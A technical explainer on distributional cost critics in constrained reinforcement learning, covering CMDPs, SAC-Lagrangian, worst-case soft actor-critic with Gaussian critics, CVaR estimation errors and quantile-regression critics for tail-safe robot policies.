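# Distributional cost critics for tail-aware constrained reinforcement learning

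## Constrained reinforcement learning and the tail of the cost

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a safety cost, which the agent must keep within a limit. A delivery robot, for example, might earn reward for reaching its destination and incur cost whenever it drives through a crowded area. Most methods limit only the average cost, so a robot can stay within the limit even if it incurs a very high cost on a few trips. A distributional cost critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that predicts the whole probability distribution of future cost. A designer can use it to limit the upper tail of that distribution, where the cost is highest.

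### The constrained problem

At each time step the agent observes a state s (for a robot, its sensor readings) and takes an action a (its motor commands). The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then returns a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a) of zero or more, and a new state s′. An episode is one run from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out.

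The episodic cost is the undiscounted sum of costs over one complete episode. The cost return C(s, a) is the sum of the costs that follow from a given state and action, usually with later costs shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37. Both sums are random variables because the same policy can incur different costs in different episodes.

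A critic is a learned function that predicts a return from a state and an action. (The policy, in this division of labour, is the actor.) An ordinary cost critic predicts only the expected cost return, Qᶜ(s, a), which satisfies the Bellman equation:

Qᶜ(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[Qᶜ(s′, a′)]

The expectation is over the next state s′ and the next action a′ that the policy takes there. The expected cost from the current step on is the cost now plus the discounted expected cost from the next step on. The equation also gives us a way to train the critic. After observing one step, we compute the right-hand side using the critic's own prediction at s′, then move the left-hand side towards it. This is called bootstrapping, and it allows training before an episode finishes. It also helps explain why expected cost became the norm. As Kim and Oh note in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning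 Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), standard Bellman methods apply unchanged to a safety critic as long as the constraint is on an expectation.

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A CMDP consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities, reward and cost just described, together with a budget d, the largest cost that the constraint allows. The task is to find the policy that solves

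maximise E[total reward] subject to E[episodic cost] ≤ d.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. A cost budget states a safety requirement directly, whereas nobody can work out before training what fixed penalty, subtracted from the reward, would meet that requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Ray and colleagues also address the objection that constraints merely move the problem, since someone must still write the cost function and may write it badly. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should transfer between tasks better than a task reward does. The objection keeps some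 force for everything that follows, because a tail constraint on a badly chosen cost controls the tail of the wrong quantity.

The most common way to solve a CMDP is to fold the constraint into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[total reward] − λ (E[episodic cost] − d), with λ ≥ 0

The Lagrange multiplier λ, here called the safety multiplier, sets how heavily cost counts against reward. The designer chooses the cost budget, and training finds λ by adjusting it to lower L while adjusting the policy to raise L. When average cost exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, so lowering L means raising λ, which penalises the policy more heavily for cost. When average cost is below the budget, λ falls towards zero.

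In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 16 safe-learning algorithms and found that costs tend to oscillate around the budget more under Lagrangian methods than under methods that project each policy update back towards the allowed set. Setting the multiplier's learning rate too high makes the oscillation worse. Lagrangian methods also have a limitation that tuning cannot remove, because the update to λ depends only on the gap between mean cost and budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, point out that two policies with the same mean cost therefore produce the same update, however differently their costs are spread across episodes.

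### SAC-Lagrangian

Much of the work on distributional cost critics starts from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). SAC maximises both reward and the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, so the agent keeps exploring instead of settling early on one behaviour. SAC is also off-policy, meaning that it stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly, so it needs less fresh experience than methods that discard old data.

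SAC's policy minimises the average of β log π(a | s) − Qʳ(s, a), where Qʳ is a critic for reward (and future entropy) and β weights entropy against reward. SAC trains two reward critics and uses the smaller prediction to counteract a tendency to overestimate. A follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), added a way to tune β automatically by treating a minimum level of entropy as a constraint with β as its multiplier. That paper calls this weight α, but below α refers to tail risk.

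SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a safety multiplier. It goes back to Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, who taught a small four-legged robot to walk without toppling. Their constraint limited the tilt of the robot's torso, to 15 degrees of pitch and 30 of roll, and it applied at every time step. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, set out the version for accumulated cost. It trains the policy and the multiplier on two losses:

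actor loss = E[β log π(a | s) − Qʳ(s, a) + λ Qᶜ(s, a)]

multiplier loss = E[λ (d − Qᶜ(s, a))]

The states come from the replay buffer and the actions from the current policy. Gradient descent on the second loss raises λ when the average predicted cost is above d and lowers it when the average is below d. Since Qᶜ is discounted and safety budgets usually limit the undiscounted cost of a whole episode, Yang and colleagues first convert d to a discounted equivalent. Their own algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), keeps this structure but replaces Qᶜ in both losses with a measure of the cost's upper tail.

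### The benchmark tasks

Most experiments in this field use two suites of simulated robots: Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, from Ji and colleagues. In the navigation tasks, a robot must reach a series of goals (Goal), press the right buttons (Button) or push a box to a target (Push) while avoiding obstacles such as marked danger zones, fragile vases and moving "gremlins". The robot may be Point, which turns and drives forwards or backwards, the two-wheeled Car, or the four-legged Doggo. Names combine robot, task and difficulty, so PointGoal2 is the Point robot on the Goal task with denser obstacles than PointGoal1. The layout changes at random every episode. In the velocity, or locomotion, tasks, simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant earn reward for running but must stay below a speed threshold. A step generally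 costs 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The usual budget is 25 over an episode of 1,000 steps, so the agent may be unsafe 2.5% of the time on average. In tests by Ji and colleagues, an unconstrained algorithm exceeded this budget, with a mean cost of 48 on PointGoal1 and 944 on the Ant velocity task. Some researchers change the settings, which makes costs hard to compare across papers. For instance, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) makes the simulation time step in the navigation tasks 2.5 times as long to speed up learning.

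### What the average hides

A policy can meet a mean-cost budget and still exceed it in most episodes. Yang and colleagues give an example with two time steps and a budget of 1.95. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, for no reward and no cost. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 has a mean episodic cost of 1.8, which is within budget. But in 81% of episodes it moves twice and incurs a cost of 2.

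The overshoot there is frequent but trivial, 0.05 above the limit. The more worrying case is the reverse, an overshoot that is rare and large. Two invented policies will serve to illustrate it:

- **Example A.** Episodic cost is 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10%.
- **Example B.** Episodic cost is 0 in 99% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 1%.

A and B both have a mean cost of 10, well within a budget of 25. In a velocity task, the bad episode in B is one where the robot speeds on every step. A mean-cost constraint treats A, B and a policy that costs exactly 10 in every episode as equally safe. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) make the more general point in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that expected cost cannot distinguish infrequent severe events from frequent mild ones. They propose tracking how many unsafe steps occur in a row. The remedy relevant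 to this report is to constrain the tail of the cost distribution.

### Quantiles, VaR and CVaR

For a level u between 0 and 1, the quantile function F⁻¹(u) gives the smallest cost that an episode stays at or below with probability at least u. In example A, it is 0 for u up to 0.9 and 100 above that.

Value at risk, or VaR, is a single point on this curve, F⁻¹(1 − α). An episode costs more than the VaR with probability at most α. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages the curve from that point upwards:

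CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of costs. Throughout, α is the probability mass of the upper tail, so α = 0.1 refers to the worst tenth of episodes. A smaller α gives a more cautious measure, and α = 1 gives the mean.

| | Mean | VaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | VaR, α = 0.01 | CVaR, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
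| Example A | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Example B | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |

VaR does badly on these examples. At α = 0.1 it stops just short of the bad episodes and gives 0 for both policies. At α = 0.01 it makes B look safer than A, because it takes no account of how large the costs beyond the quantile are. CVaR does take account of them, but it depends heavily on the choice of α. At α = 0.1 it cannot separate the two policies: the worst tenth of B is one part catastrophe and nine parts nothing, which averages to 100. The difference appears only at α = 0.01. (CVaR belongs to a wider family, the distortion risk measures, which weight the quantiles in other ways.)

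Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when its measured episodic CVaR at α = 0.1 is within the budget. They measure this by running the finished policy for 100 episodes and averaging the ten highest episode costs. With a budget of 25, neither A nor B passes, and many trained navigation policies fail too. A policy can pass even if some episodes exceed the budget, because only the average of the worst ten has to be within it.

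Papers differ on whether α denotes the upper-tail mass, as it does here, or the confidence level. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses it for the confidence level, so α = 0.95 there corresponds to α = 0.05 here. But the same paper also describes CVaR in words as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses, which fits the upper-tail convention, so the formula is a safer guide than the prose. A factor of 1/α in front means that α is the upper-tail mass, and 1/(1 − α) means that it is the confidence level.

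Yang and colleagues define CVaR as the expected cost given that cost is at least the VaR. This agrees with the integral above for a continuous distribution, such as the Gaussian they fit, but not for example A. There, the VaR at α = 0.1 is 0 and every episode costs at least 0, so their definition gives the ordinary mean, 10, instead of the correct value, 100. The same problem can arise in real evaluations, because benchmark costs are counts of unsafe steps, often with many zeros.

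### Randomness and ignorance

A distributional cost critic is meant to describe aleatoric uncertainty about future cost, which is randomness in the outcomes themselves. This randomness comes from the policy's random actions, chance in the environment and the random layout at the start of an episode. Even someone who knew everything about example A could not say whether the next episode will cost 0 or 100. The critic is not meant to describe epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data would reduce. If a critic has trained on only five episodes of A, there is a 59% chance that all five had zero cost, and the critic may then predict zero cost with no spread. That prediction would be badly wrong, and no one could detect the error from the predicted distribution alone.

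The predicted distribution is supposed to capture randomness in the cost. Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty that comes from limited data by training several critics and measuring how far they disagree. The algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming test uses the upper tail of each critic's distribution in the penalty on the policy and the disagreement between critics to guide exploration.

### Where the tail constraint came from

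The goal of constraining the tail is older than distributional cost critics. Chow and colleagues set it out for reinforcement learning at a time when, by their account, only a few papers had treated risk as a constraint rather than as something to minimise. They considered a limit on CVaR and also a chance constraint, which caps the probability that total cost reaches a given level. Their CVaR algorithms rest on a formula from the finance literature, here with α as upper-tail mass:

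CVaR(α) = the minimum over ν of ν + (1/α) E[max(C − ν, 0)]

Here C is the cost and ν is a trial threshold. The VaR is a value of ν that attains the minimum. In example A with α = 0.1, the expression being minimized equals 100 for any ν from 0 to 100. The formula describes the tail using an ordinary expectation, which can be estimated from sampled episodes. The algorithms adjust ν, the policy and the multiplier together. Chow and colleagues proved that they converge to locally optimal policies for problems with finitely many states, and tested them on an optimal-stopping problem and on choosing online advertisements.

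CVaR is hard to estimate from samples because only one episode in ten belongs to the worst tenth, so most of the data carries little information about it. Kim and Oh add that the estimation error can grow when the state has many dimensions, as a robot's does. A critic also cannot simply learn CVaR through the Bellman equation above, because the CVaR of a sum is not generally the sum of the CVaRs of its parts.

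In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained a critic to estimate the distribution of the return and computed CVaR from that estimate in closed form. This avoided the long runs of sampled episodes that earlier methods needed. WCSAC applies the same idea to safety cost. The constraint then acts on a tail that the critic predicts, so how well it protects the agent depends on how closely that prediction matches the costs of real episodes.

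## Gaussian cost critics and the original worst-case soft actor-critic

The simplest distributional cost critic models the cost return as Gaussian. It predicts the mean and variance for each state and action, and a short formula then gives the CVaR. The original WCSAC (2021) used this critic, and researchers still use the Gaussian version as a baseline, as in *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026). It needs only one more network than SAC-Lagrangian. However, safety costs are often zero in most episodes and large in a few, and a Gaussian fits that distribution poorly.

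### A Bellman equation for distributions

The ordinary Bellman equation says that two numbers are equal. The distributional Bellman equation says the same of two distributions:

C(s, a) =ᴰ c(s, a) + γ C(s′, a′)

The D over the equals sign means "has the same distribution as". We can sample the right-hand side by drawing the next state s′ from the environment and the next action a′ from the policy, then drawing a cost return for that pair, discounting it and adding the immediate cost. The histogram of many such samples matches that of C(s, a).

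Suppose a robot's next step has a cost of 1 and leads with equal probability to an empty corridor, where the remaining cost is 0, or to a crowd, where the remaining cost is 10 or 20 with equal probability. Ignoring discounting, the cost return is 1 with probability 1/2, 11 with probability 1/4 and 21 with probability 1/4. Its mean is 8.5, which the ordinary Bellman equation also gives as 1 plus the average of 0 and 15. But we can't tell from the mean alone that the cost return is 21 a quarter of the time.

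No critic can store an arbitrary distribution for every state of a continuous task, so the designer has to choose a summary. The Gaussian critic uses the mean and variance, partly because the variance has its own Bellman equation.

### The variance recursion

Write Q and V for the mean and variance of the cost return at (s, a), and C′, Q′ and V′ for the cost return, its mean and its variance at (s′, a′). Squaring the right-hand side of the distributional equation gives

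c² + 2γ c C′ + γ² C′²

Now take expectations. The expected value of C′ is E[Q′]. The second moment of a random variable, the expectation of its square, is its variance plus its squared mean, so the expected value of C′² is E[V′ + Q′²]. Subtracting Q² from the total leaves the variance:

V = c² + 2γ c E[Q′] + γ² E[V′ + Q′²] − Q²

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* proves this recursion for reward, and Yang and colleagues carry it over to cost. It gets shorter if we substitute Q = c + γ E[Q′], because every term containing the immediate cost cancels:

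V = γ² (E[V′] + Var[Q′])

So the variance is the average variance remaining after the next step plus the variance in expected remaining cost across the places where the agent might end up. In the robot example, the corridor has variance 0 and the crowd 25, which average 12.5. The expected remaining costs, 0 and 15, have variance 56.25. The total is 68.75, the same as a direct calculation from the three possible costs.

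The immediate cost adds no variance because the state and action determine it. Variance is discounted by γ² at each step, so with γ = 0.99, the variance a hundred steps ahead has a weight of about 0.13, compared with 0.37 for the mean cost.

The recursion holds for any cost return with finite variance, so a Gaussian critic can in principle learn the exact mean and variance even when the return is far from Gaussian.

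### Worst Cases Policy Gradients

The Gaussian critic came from work on reward, with no cost budget. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* trained simulated cars to turn left across traffic and to merge onto a highway. The policy maximised the CVaR of the return, which for a reward is the average of the lowest outcomes. A single network predicted the mean and variance of the return, with an output function that kept the variance positive. The policy and the critic also took the risk level α as an input, and α was drawn at random for each training episode. Changing α could therefore make the same trained policy drive more or less cautiously.

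The researchers had first tried raising the penalty for a collision from 50 to values such as 1,000, but the resulting policies often did not attempt the manoeuvre. The CVaR policies did better on the left turn. In traffic that was denser and up to 15 metres per second faster than in training, the policy at α = 0.02 had no collisions in 100 trials and completed every turn. At α = 1 it collided in 21% of trials.

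The merging results are less favorable. In harder traffic than in training, the cautious policy at α = 0.02 almost never collided, but much of that safety came from not merging, as it completed only 1% to 7% of its merges. The policy at α = 0.6 completed 70% to 94% and collided in at most 2% of trials.

The paper also includes a policy-gradient theorem for CVaR, but the theorem gives little support because it assumes a deterministic policy and deterministic transitions. Under those assumptions, the return from a given state and action has zero variance, so its CVaR equals its mean and there is no risk to avoid.

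### Two networks and a loss

Yang and colleagues use two separate networks for cost, one for the mean and one for the variance. They say the split adds no parameters, because each network can be smaller than a joint one. The split also allows a clean comparison with SAC-Lagrangian, since removing the variance network leaves that method's cost critic.

To train the networks, we need a measure of how far the predicted distribution is from its target. Both papers use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which takes the gap between two quantile functions at each level, squares it, averages over all levels and takes the square root. For two Gaussians the squared distance is simple:

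(Q₁ − Q₂)² + (√V₁ − √V₂)²

The mean network minimises the first term and the variance network minimises the second. The papers write the second term in a matrix form that reduces to this one for a single cost. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* justifies the choice with an earlier result that repeatedly applying the distributional Bellman equation brings any two candidate distributions closer in Wasserstein distance. That result assumes exact updates, but neural networks trained on samples make only approximate ones.

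The sampling matters more than it might seem. The variance recursion averages over all possible next states, but a stored transition contains only one. With y = c + γQ′ for that one next state, the target for the variance is

y² − Q² + γ² V′

Just before the outcome of example A is decided, the next state has a 0.9 probability of leading to no cost and a 0.1 probability of leading to a cost of 100, so the mean is 10. Ignoring discounting, the variance target is −100 in the first case and 9,900 in the second. These average to 900, which is the correct variance. But the loss needs the square root of each target, so the program has to replace the negative one, say with zero. The network then learns the average of the square roots, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 99.5, or about 10, while the true standard deviation is 30. Training on single sampled next states can thus make the critic badly underestimate the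 spread, even without any assumption about the shape of the tail.

### The closed form for CVaR

The Gaussian assumption is needed for the last step, from mean and variance to CVaR. Let φ be the density of the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ be its cumulative distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its quantile function. The worst fraction α of outcomes lies above the threshold z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α). The integral of xφ(x) from z upwards is φ(z), because the derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x). Dividing by the tail mass α gives the average outcome in the tail. Since the curve is symmetric, φ(z) equals φ(Φ⁻¹(α)), and rescaling to mean Q and standard deviation √V gives

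Γ(s, a, α) = Q + k(α) √V, with k(α) = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

Γ is WCSAC's estimate of the CVaR of the cost return. WCSAC computes it without sampling, which is convenient because training requires it for every transition in every update.

| α | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k(α) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 2.06 | 2.67 |

The risk level enters the algorithm only through k, the weight on the standard deviation. At α = 0.1, Gaussian WCSAC constrains the mean plus 1.76 standard deviations, and the critic learns nothing about the worst tenth of outcomes beyond those two statistics. Going from the worst tenth to the worst hundredth raises k by only about half.

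The formula appears in several versions, not all of them equivalent. Hou and colleagues use α for the confidence level and divide by 1 − α, so their 0.95 corresponds to 0.05 here. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* correctly subtracts the standard-deviation term, since it deals with the lower tail of a reward, but prints the coefficient as φ(α)/Φ(α). That would be correct if α were the threshold z, but the paper defines it as a percentile. With α as a percentile, the printed coefficient is 0.79 at α = 0.02, where the correct value is 2.42, and 0.29 at α = 1, where it should be 0. If the code used the printed formula, even the most cautious cars were trained to optimise roughly the average of the worst half of outcomes. WCSAC's version is the one to use when reimplementing the method.

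### The WCSAC training loop

WCSAC alternates between gathering experience and learning from it. In the gathering phase the current policy acts in the environment and the program fills the replay buffer. In the learning phase it repeats the following steps on random batches from the buffer:

1. Move both reward critics towards r + γ(Qʳ(s′, a′) − β log π(a′ | s′)), where a′ is a fresh action from the current policy. The term with β rewards entropy. As in SAC, the smaller of the two reward predictions is the one in use.
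2. Move the mean-cost network towards c + γQ′ and the variance network towards the target from the variance recursion.
3. Compute Γ from the two cost networks and adjust the policy to lower the actor loss below.
4. Adjust the entropy weight β and the safety multiplier λ.
5. Move the target networks a small way towards the networks they copy.

The target networks are slow-moving copies of the two reward critics and the two cost networks, and they supply the predictions at the next state. Without them, each update to a critic would also shift its own training targets, which can make bootstrapping unstable.

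The losses for the policy and the safety multiplier are those of SAC-Lagrangian with Γ in place of Qᶜ:

actor loss = E[β log π(a | s) − Qʳ(s, a) + λ Γ(s, a, α)]

multiplier loss = E[λ (d − Γ(s, a, α))]

The actor loss pushes the policy towards one that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp((Qʳ − λΓ)/β). If two actions have the same Qʳ but one has a CVaR higher by Δ, that policy takes the riskier action exp(−λΔ/β) times as often as the other.

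The entropy weight β has a similar loss, E[−β (log π(a | s) + h)], where h is the minimum entropy. β rises when the policy's entropy falls below h. Yang and colleagues recommend a low minimum, or none, when safety is critical, because random actions late in training incur cost. In a longer journal version, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) add that λ usually needs a higher learning rate than the networks, because otherwise the penalty grows too slowly to make the policy safe. They also pass both weights through a function that keeps them positive.

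WCSAC has two reward critics but only one mean network and one variance network for cost. The policy can therefore drift towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

The budget in these losses is a discounted one. For an episode of T steps, Yang and colleagues replace the episodic budget d with

d (1 − γᵀ) / ((1 − γ) T)

With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, a budget of 25 becomes 2.5. The conversion assumes that cost accrues evenly over the episode. They acknowledge that this is not strictly true and that many episodes have no cost early on. It is a rough fit for a tail constraint in particular, since 25 unsafe steps in a row have a discounted cost of about 22 when they begin, nearly nine times the converted budget. (Γ also describes the cost from a given state and action onwards, whereas a safety budget usually applies to a whole episode.)

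### What α does to the policy

At α = 1, the tail is the whole distribution. The threshold Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite and φ is zero there, so Γ equals Qᶜ and both losses become those of SAC-Lagrangian. The variance network still trains, but its output no longer affects either loss. Yang and colleagues therefore describe SAC-Lagrangian as WCSAC with α = 1 and use their own code at that setting as the mean-cost baseline.

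Yang and colleagues examined smaller values of α by plotting the paths of trained robots in a simple task with one fixed hazard between the robot and its goal. Plain SAC, which ignores cost, drove straight through the hazard. SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC at α = 0.9 drove through part of it to save time, while staying within the cost budget. At α = 0.5 the robot was more careful, and at α = 0.1 it tended to go around the hazard.

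The two-step example from their paper shows how the constraint changes. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step, at a cost of 1 per move, meets its mean-cost budget of 1.95, yet its total cost exceeds that budget with probability 0.81. A mean-cost critic estimates an expected total of 1.9 if the agent chooses to move at the first step and 0.9 if it chooses to stay put. Both are within budget, so the multiplier falls.

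After a first move, the only uncertainty is whether the agent moves again, which has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and standard deviation 0.3. With the variance included, the closed form at α = 0.1 gives 1.9 + 1.76 × 0.3, or about 2.43, so the penalty on a first move is now based on a cost well above the budget. That is the right outcome, but the estimate is slightly odd, since no episode can cost more than 2.

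The closed form can also underestimate the CVaR in the same example. If the agent moves with probability 0.2 at the second step, then after a first move the total cost is 2 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise. The worst tenth of outcomes all cost 2, so the true CVaR is 2, but the closed form gives 1.2 + 1.76 × 0.4, or about 1.90. An agent that exceeds the budget in a fifth of such cases therefore appears to satisfy a constraint on its worst tenth.

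### How wrong the closed form can be

We know the exact mean and variance of the cost in examples A and B, so we can check the formula without estimation error. Both have a mean of 10. The standard deviation is 30 in A, where a tenth of episodes have a cost of 100, and 99.5 in B, where one in a hundred has a cost of 1,000.

| | True CVaR | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Example A, α = 0.5 | 20 | 34 |
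| Example A, α = 0.1 | 100 | 63 |
| Example B, α = 0.1 | 100 | 185 |
| Example B, α = 0.01 | 1,000 | 275 |

The Gaussian estimate can be too low or too high, depending on how α compares with the frequency of bad episodes. When α equals that frequency, the tail consists entirely of bad episodes, and the estimate is far too low. When α is several times larger, the tail is mostly harmless episodes that dilute the bad ones, but the standard deviation does not shrink to match, so the estimate is too high. The estimate switches from too low to too high at about α = 0.19 in A and 0.046 in B. Designers usually don't know how often disasters happen, and without that frequency they cannot tell which error to expect.

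Yang and colleagues warn only about underestimation. They sketch a skewed cost distribution for which a Gaussian with the correct mean and standard deviation underestimates both the quantile and the CVaR, and they conclude that the agent may settle on an unsafe policy. Overestimation is less dangerous but still harmful. In example A with α = 0.5 and a budget of 25, the policy satisfies the constraint, but the Gaussian critic's overestimate would keep raising the multiplier and reduce reward unnecessarily.

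A policy can also pass wrongly. If the cost of each bad episode in A is reduced from 100 to 30, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 9. At α = 0.1, the closed form then gives about 19, which is within a budget of 25, but the true CVaR is 30.

There is a limit to how far the Gaussian can underestimate. For any distribution with mean Q and standard deviation √V, the CVaR is at most

Q + √((1 − α)/α) √V

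The bound holds because the excess of the tail average over the mean equals the covariance between the cost and an indicator of being in the tail, divided by α, and a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The coefficient on the cost's standard deviation is 3 at α = 0.1 and 9.95 at α = 0.01, compared with 1.76 and 2.67 for the Gaussian. The gap widens as α shrinks, so the Gaussian is least dependable for the rarest events. Examples A and B reach the bound at α = 0.1 and α = 0.01 respectively, so they are the worst cases for their mean and variance.

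One could put the larger coefficient into WCSAC and never underestimate the CVaR, provided the mean and variance were right. The price would be severe caution whenever costs really were close to Gaussian. Hou and colleagues make a similar comparison using Cantelli's inequality, a bound on how often any random variable can exceed its mean by a given number of standard deviations. A Gaussian goes more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 10% of the time, while Cantelli's bound allows up to 38%. (They apply it to the disagreement between several cost critics rather than to cost itself.)

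### When a Gaussian is reasonable

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* defends the Gaussian on two grounds. First, the worst reward in its driving tasks is the collision penalty, so losses are bounded and the Gaussian's thin tail is not very restrictive. Second, each Gaussian describes a single state and action, so the distribution for a state, which mixes over the policy's possible actions, can still have several peaks.

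The first argument doesn't carry over well to cost. Safety costs in the standard benchmarks are bounded too, but so are the costs in examples A and B, and the formula misses their CVaR by a wide margin. Its accuracy depends on the shape of the cost distribution within the bounds. The second argument is better, but it only helps if most of the uncertainty comes from the next action. If the uncertainty comes from the environment, such as whether a moving obstacle will turn towards the robot, the distribution of cost after a single action can also have two peaks.

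A Gaussian fits the cost return best when the return is the sum of many small, nearly independent costs, since such sums tend towards a Gaussian. Yang and colleagues built a toy task of this kind, SpyGame, and a variant with a two-peaked cost. At α = 0.1, the Gaussian critic kept the CVaR within budget in SpyGame but not in the variant. Robot navigation seems closer to the variant, because a robot that gets stuck in a hazard is unsafe at every step until it leaves.

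An underestimate is hard to recover from because λ depends only on predicted cost. If Γ is below the budget, λ falls regardless of the actual episode costs. Yang and colleagues saw this on two harder navigation tasks, where the Gaussian version's safety multiplier soon settled at a small value while the policy was still well over budget. They concluded that the algorithm had wrongly estimated the policy to be safe.

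The shape of the tail cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the same thing happened at α = 1, where the closed form adds nothing to the mean. Either the mean-cost network's estimate was too low or the discounted budget was too loose, and the experiment does not show which. Hou and colleagues had a similar problem with their own reproduction of Gaussian WCSAC, which incurred very high costs on the Ant task. They could not tell whether to blame the Gaussian model, the reuse of old data, or settings tuned for other tasks.

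## Quantile cost critics

A quantile cost critic predicts the cost return at several quantile levels between 0 and 1, without assuming a shape for the distribution. The average of its predictions at the highest levels estimates the CVaR. The critic can represent skewed and bimodal cost distributions that a Gaussian cannot, and Yang and colleagues found that WCSAC stayed within its cost budget more reliably with it than with a Gaussian critic. Unlike the Gaussian critic, however, it can miss a rare, large cost entirely and predict a mean cost of zero if it uses too few levels.

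### The quantile regression loss

Minimising squared error makes a network predict a mean. To make it predict a quantile, we use a lopsided absolute error instead. If q is the prediction for level u and C is the observed cost, the loss is

u (C − q) if C is above q, or (1 − u)(q − C) if C is below q.

At u = 0.9, a prediction that is too low by 1 has a loss of 0.9, while one that is too high by 1 has a loss of 0.1.

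To see why the minimiser is the quantile, write F(q) for the probability that the cost is at most q, and raise q slightly. With probability 1 − F(q) the cost lies above q, and the loss falls at rate u. With probability F(q) it lies at or below q, and the loss rises at rate 1 − u. On average the loss changes at the rate

(1 − u) F(q) − u (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − u.

So the expected loss falls while F(q) is below u and rises once F(q) is above u. Its minimum is at the u-quantile, where the cost is at or below q with probability u. In example A, the cost is 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest, so F(q) is 0.9 between 0 and 100. At u = 0.95 the slope there is −0.05, so the prediction rises to 100. At u = 0.85 the slope is +0.05, so the prediction falls to 0. At u = 0.9 the loss is flat between 0 and 100, and any value in that range minimises it.

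In training, each observed cost above the prediction q moves q up by a step proportional to u, and each cost below q moves it down by a step proportional to 1 − u. The step doesn't depend on how far the cost is from q, so a cost of 1,000 moves q no further than a cost just above q.

The method comes from statistics, and Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, adapted it to learning from reward. They chose it partly because it works with single samples, which can make the Gaussian critic underestimate the spread. In quantile regression, the gradients from single samples average out to the correct gradient. (The paper's prose swaps the weights for over- and underestimates, though its formula is right. Anyone who coded the prose version for cost would get the lower tail in place of the upper one.)

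### Comparing every pair of quantiles

Like other critics, a quantile critic bootstraps. Suppose it predicts N quantiles for each state and action. After one transition, the program takes the N predictions at the next state and action, discounts them, adds the immediate cost, and treats the results as N equally likely values of the cost return. It then compares each of them with each prediction at the current state:

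δᵢⱼ = c + γ qⱼ(s′, a′) − qᵢ(s, a)

The term δᵢⱼ is the temporal-difference error between quantile j at the next step and quantile i at the current step. The loss weights each δᵢⱼ according to the level of quantile i, then averages over j and sums over i.

Comparing each quantile only with its counterpart at the next state gives wrong answers, though it takes less computation. In the earlier robot example, the next step costs 1 and leads with equal probability to an empty corridor or a crowd. With levels 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, a perfect critic predicts 0, 0, 0, 0 for the corridor and 10, 10, 20, 20 for the crowd. If we match quantiles by level, the third trains on equal numbers of targets at 1 and 21 and settles at 21, because its level of 5/8 is above one half. The four predictions are then 1, 1, 21 and 21, with a mean of 11. Using all pairs pools the eight targets and gives 1, 1, 11 and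 21, with the correct mean of 8.5.

### Fixed levels and sampled levels

QR-DQN, the algorithm of Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, fixes the quantile levels in advance. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into N equal slices and predicts one cost for each, at the midpoint levels 1/(2N), 3/(2N) and so on up to 1 − 1/(2N). The midpoint is the best choice because the median of the values in a slice has the smallest average distance to them. The experiments used 32 levels in a small grid world and 200 on Atari games. QR-DQN chooses among a short list of actions and has N outputs for each. For a robot with continuous actions, the critic takes the action as an input and needs only N outputs.

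An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the level as an input, so one network can give the quantile at any level. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) turn the level into a set of 64 cosines, pass these through a small layer, and multiply the result into the network's features for the state. Each update samples one set of random levels for the current state and another for the next state, then computes the same pairwise errors. Accuracy depends on the size of the network and the amount of training rather than on a fixed number of outputs. On six Atari games, eight levels for each of the two states were enough for most of the long-run benefit.

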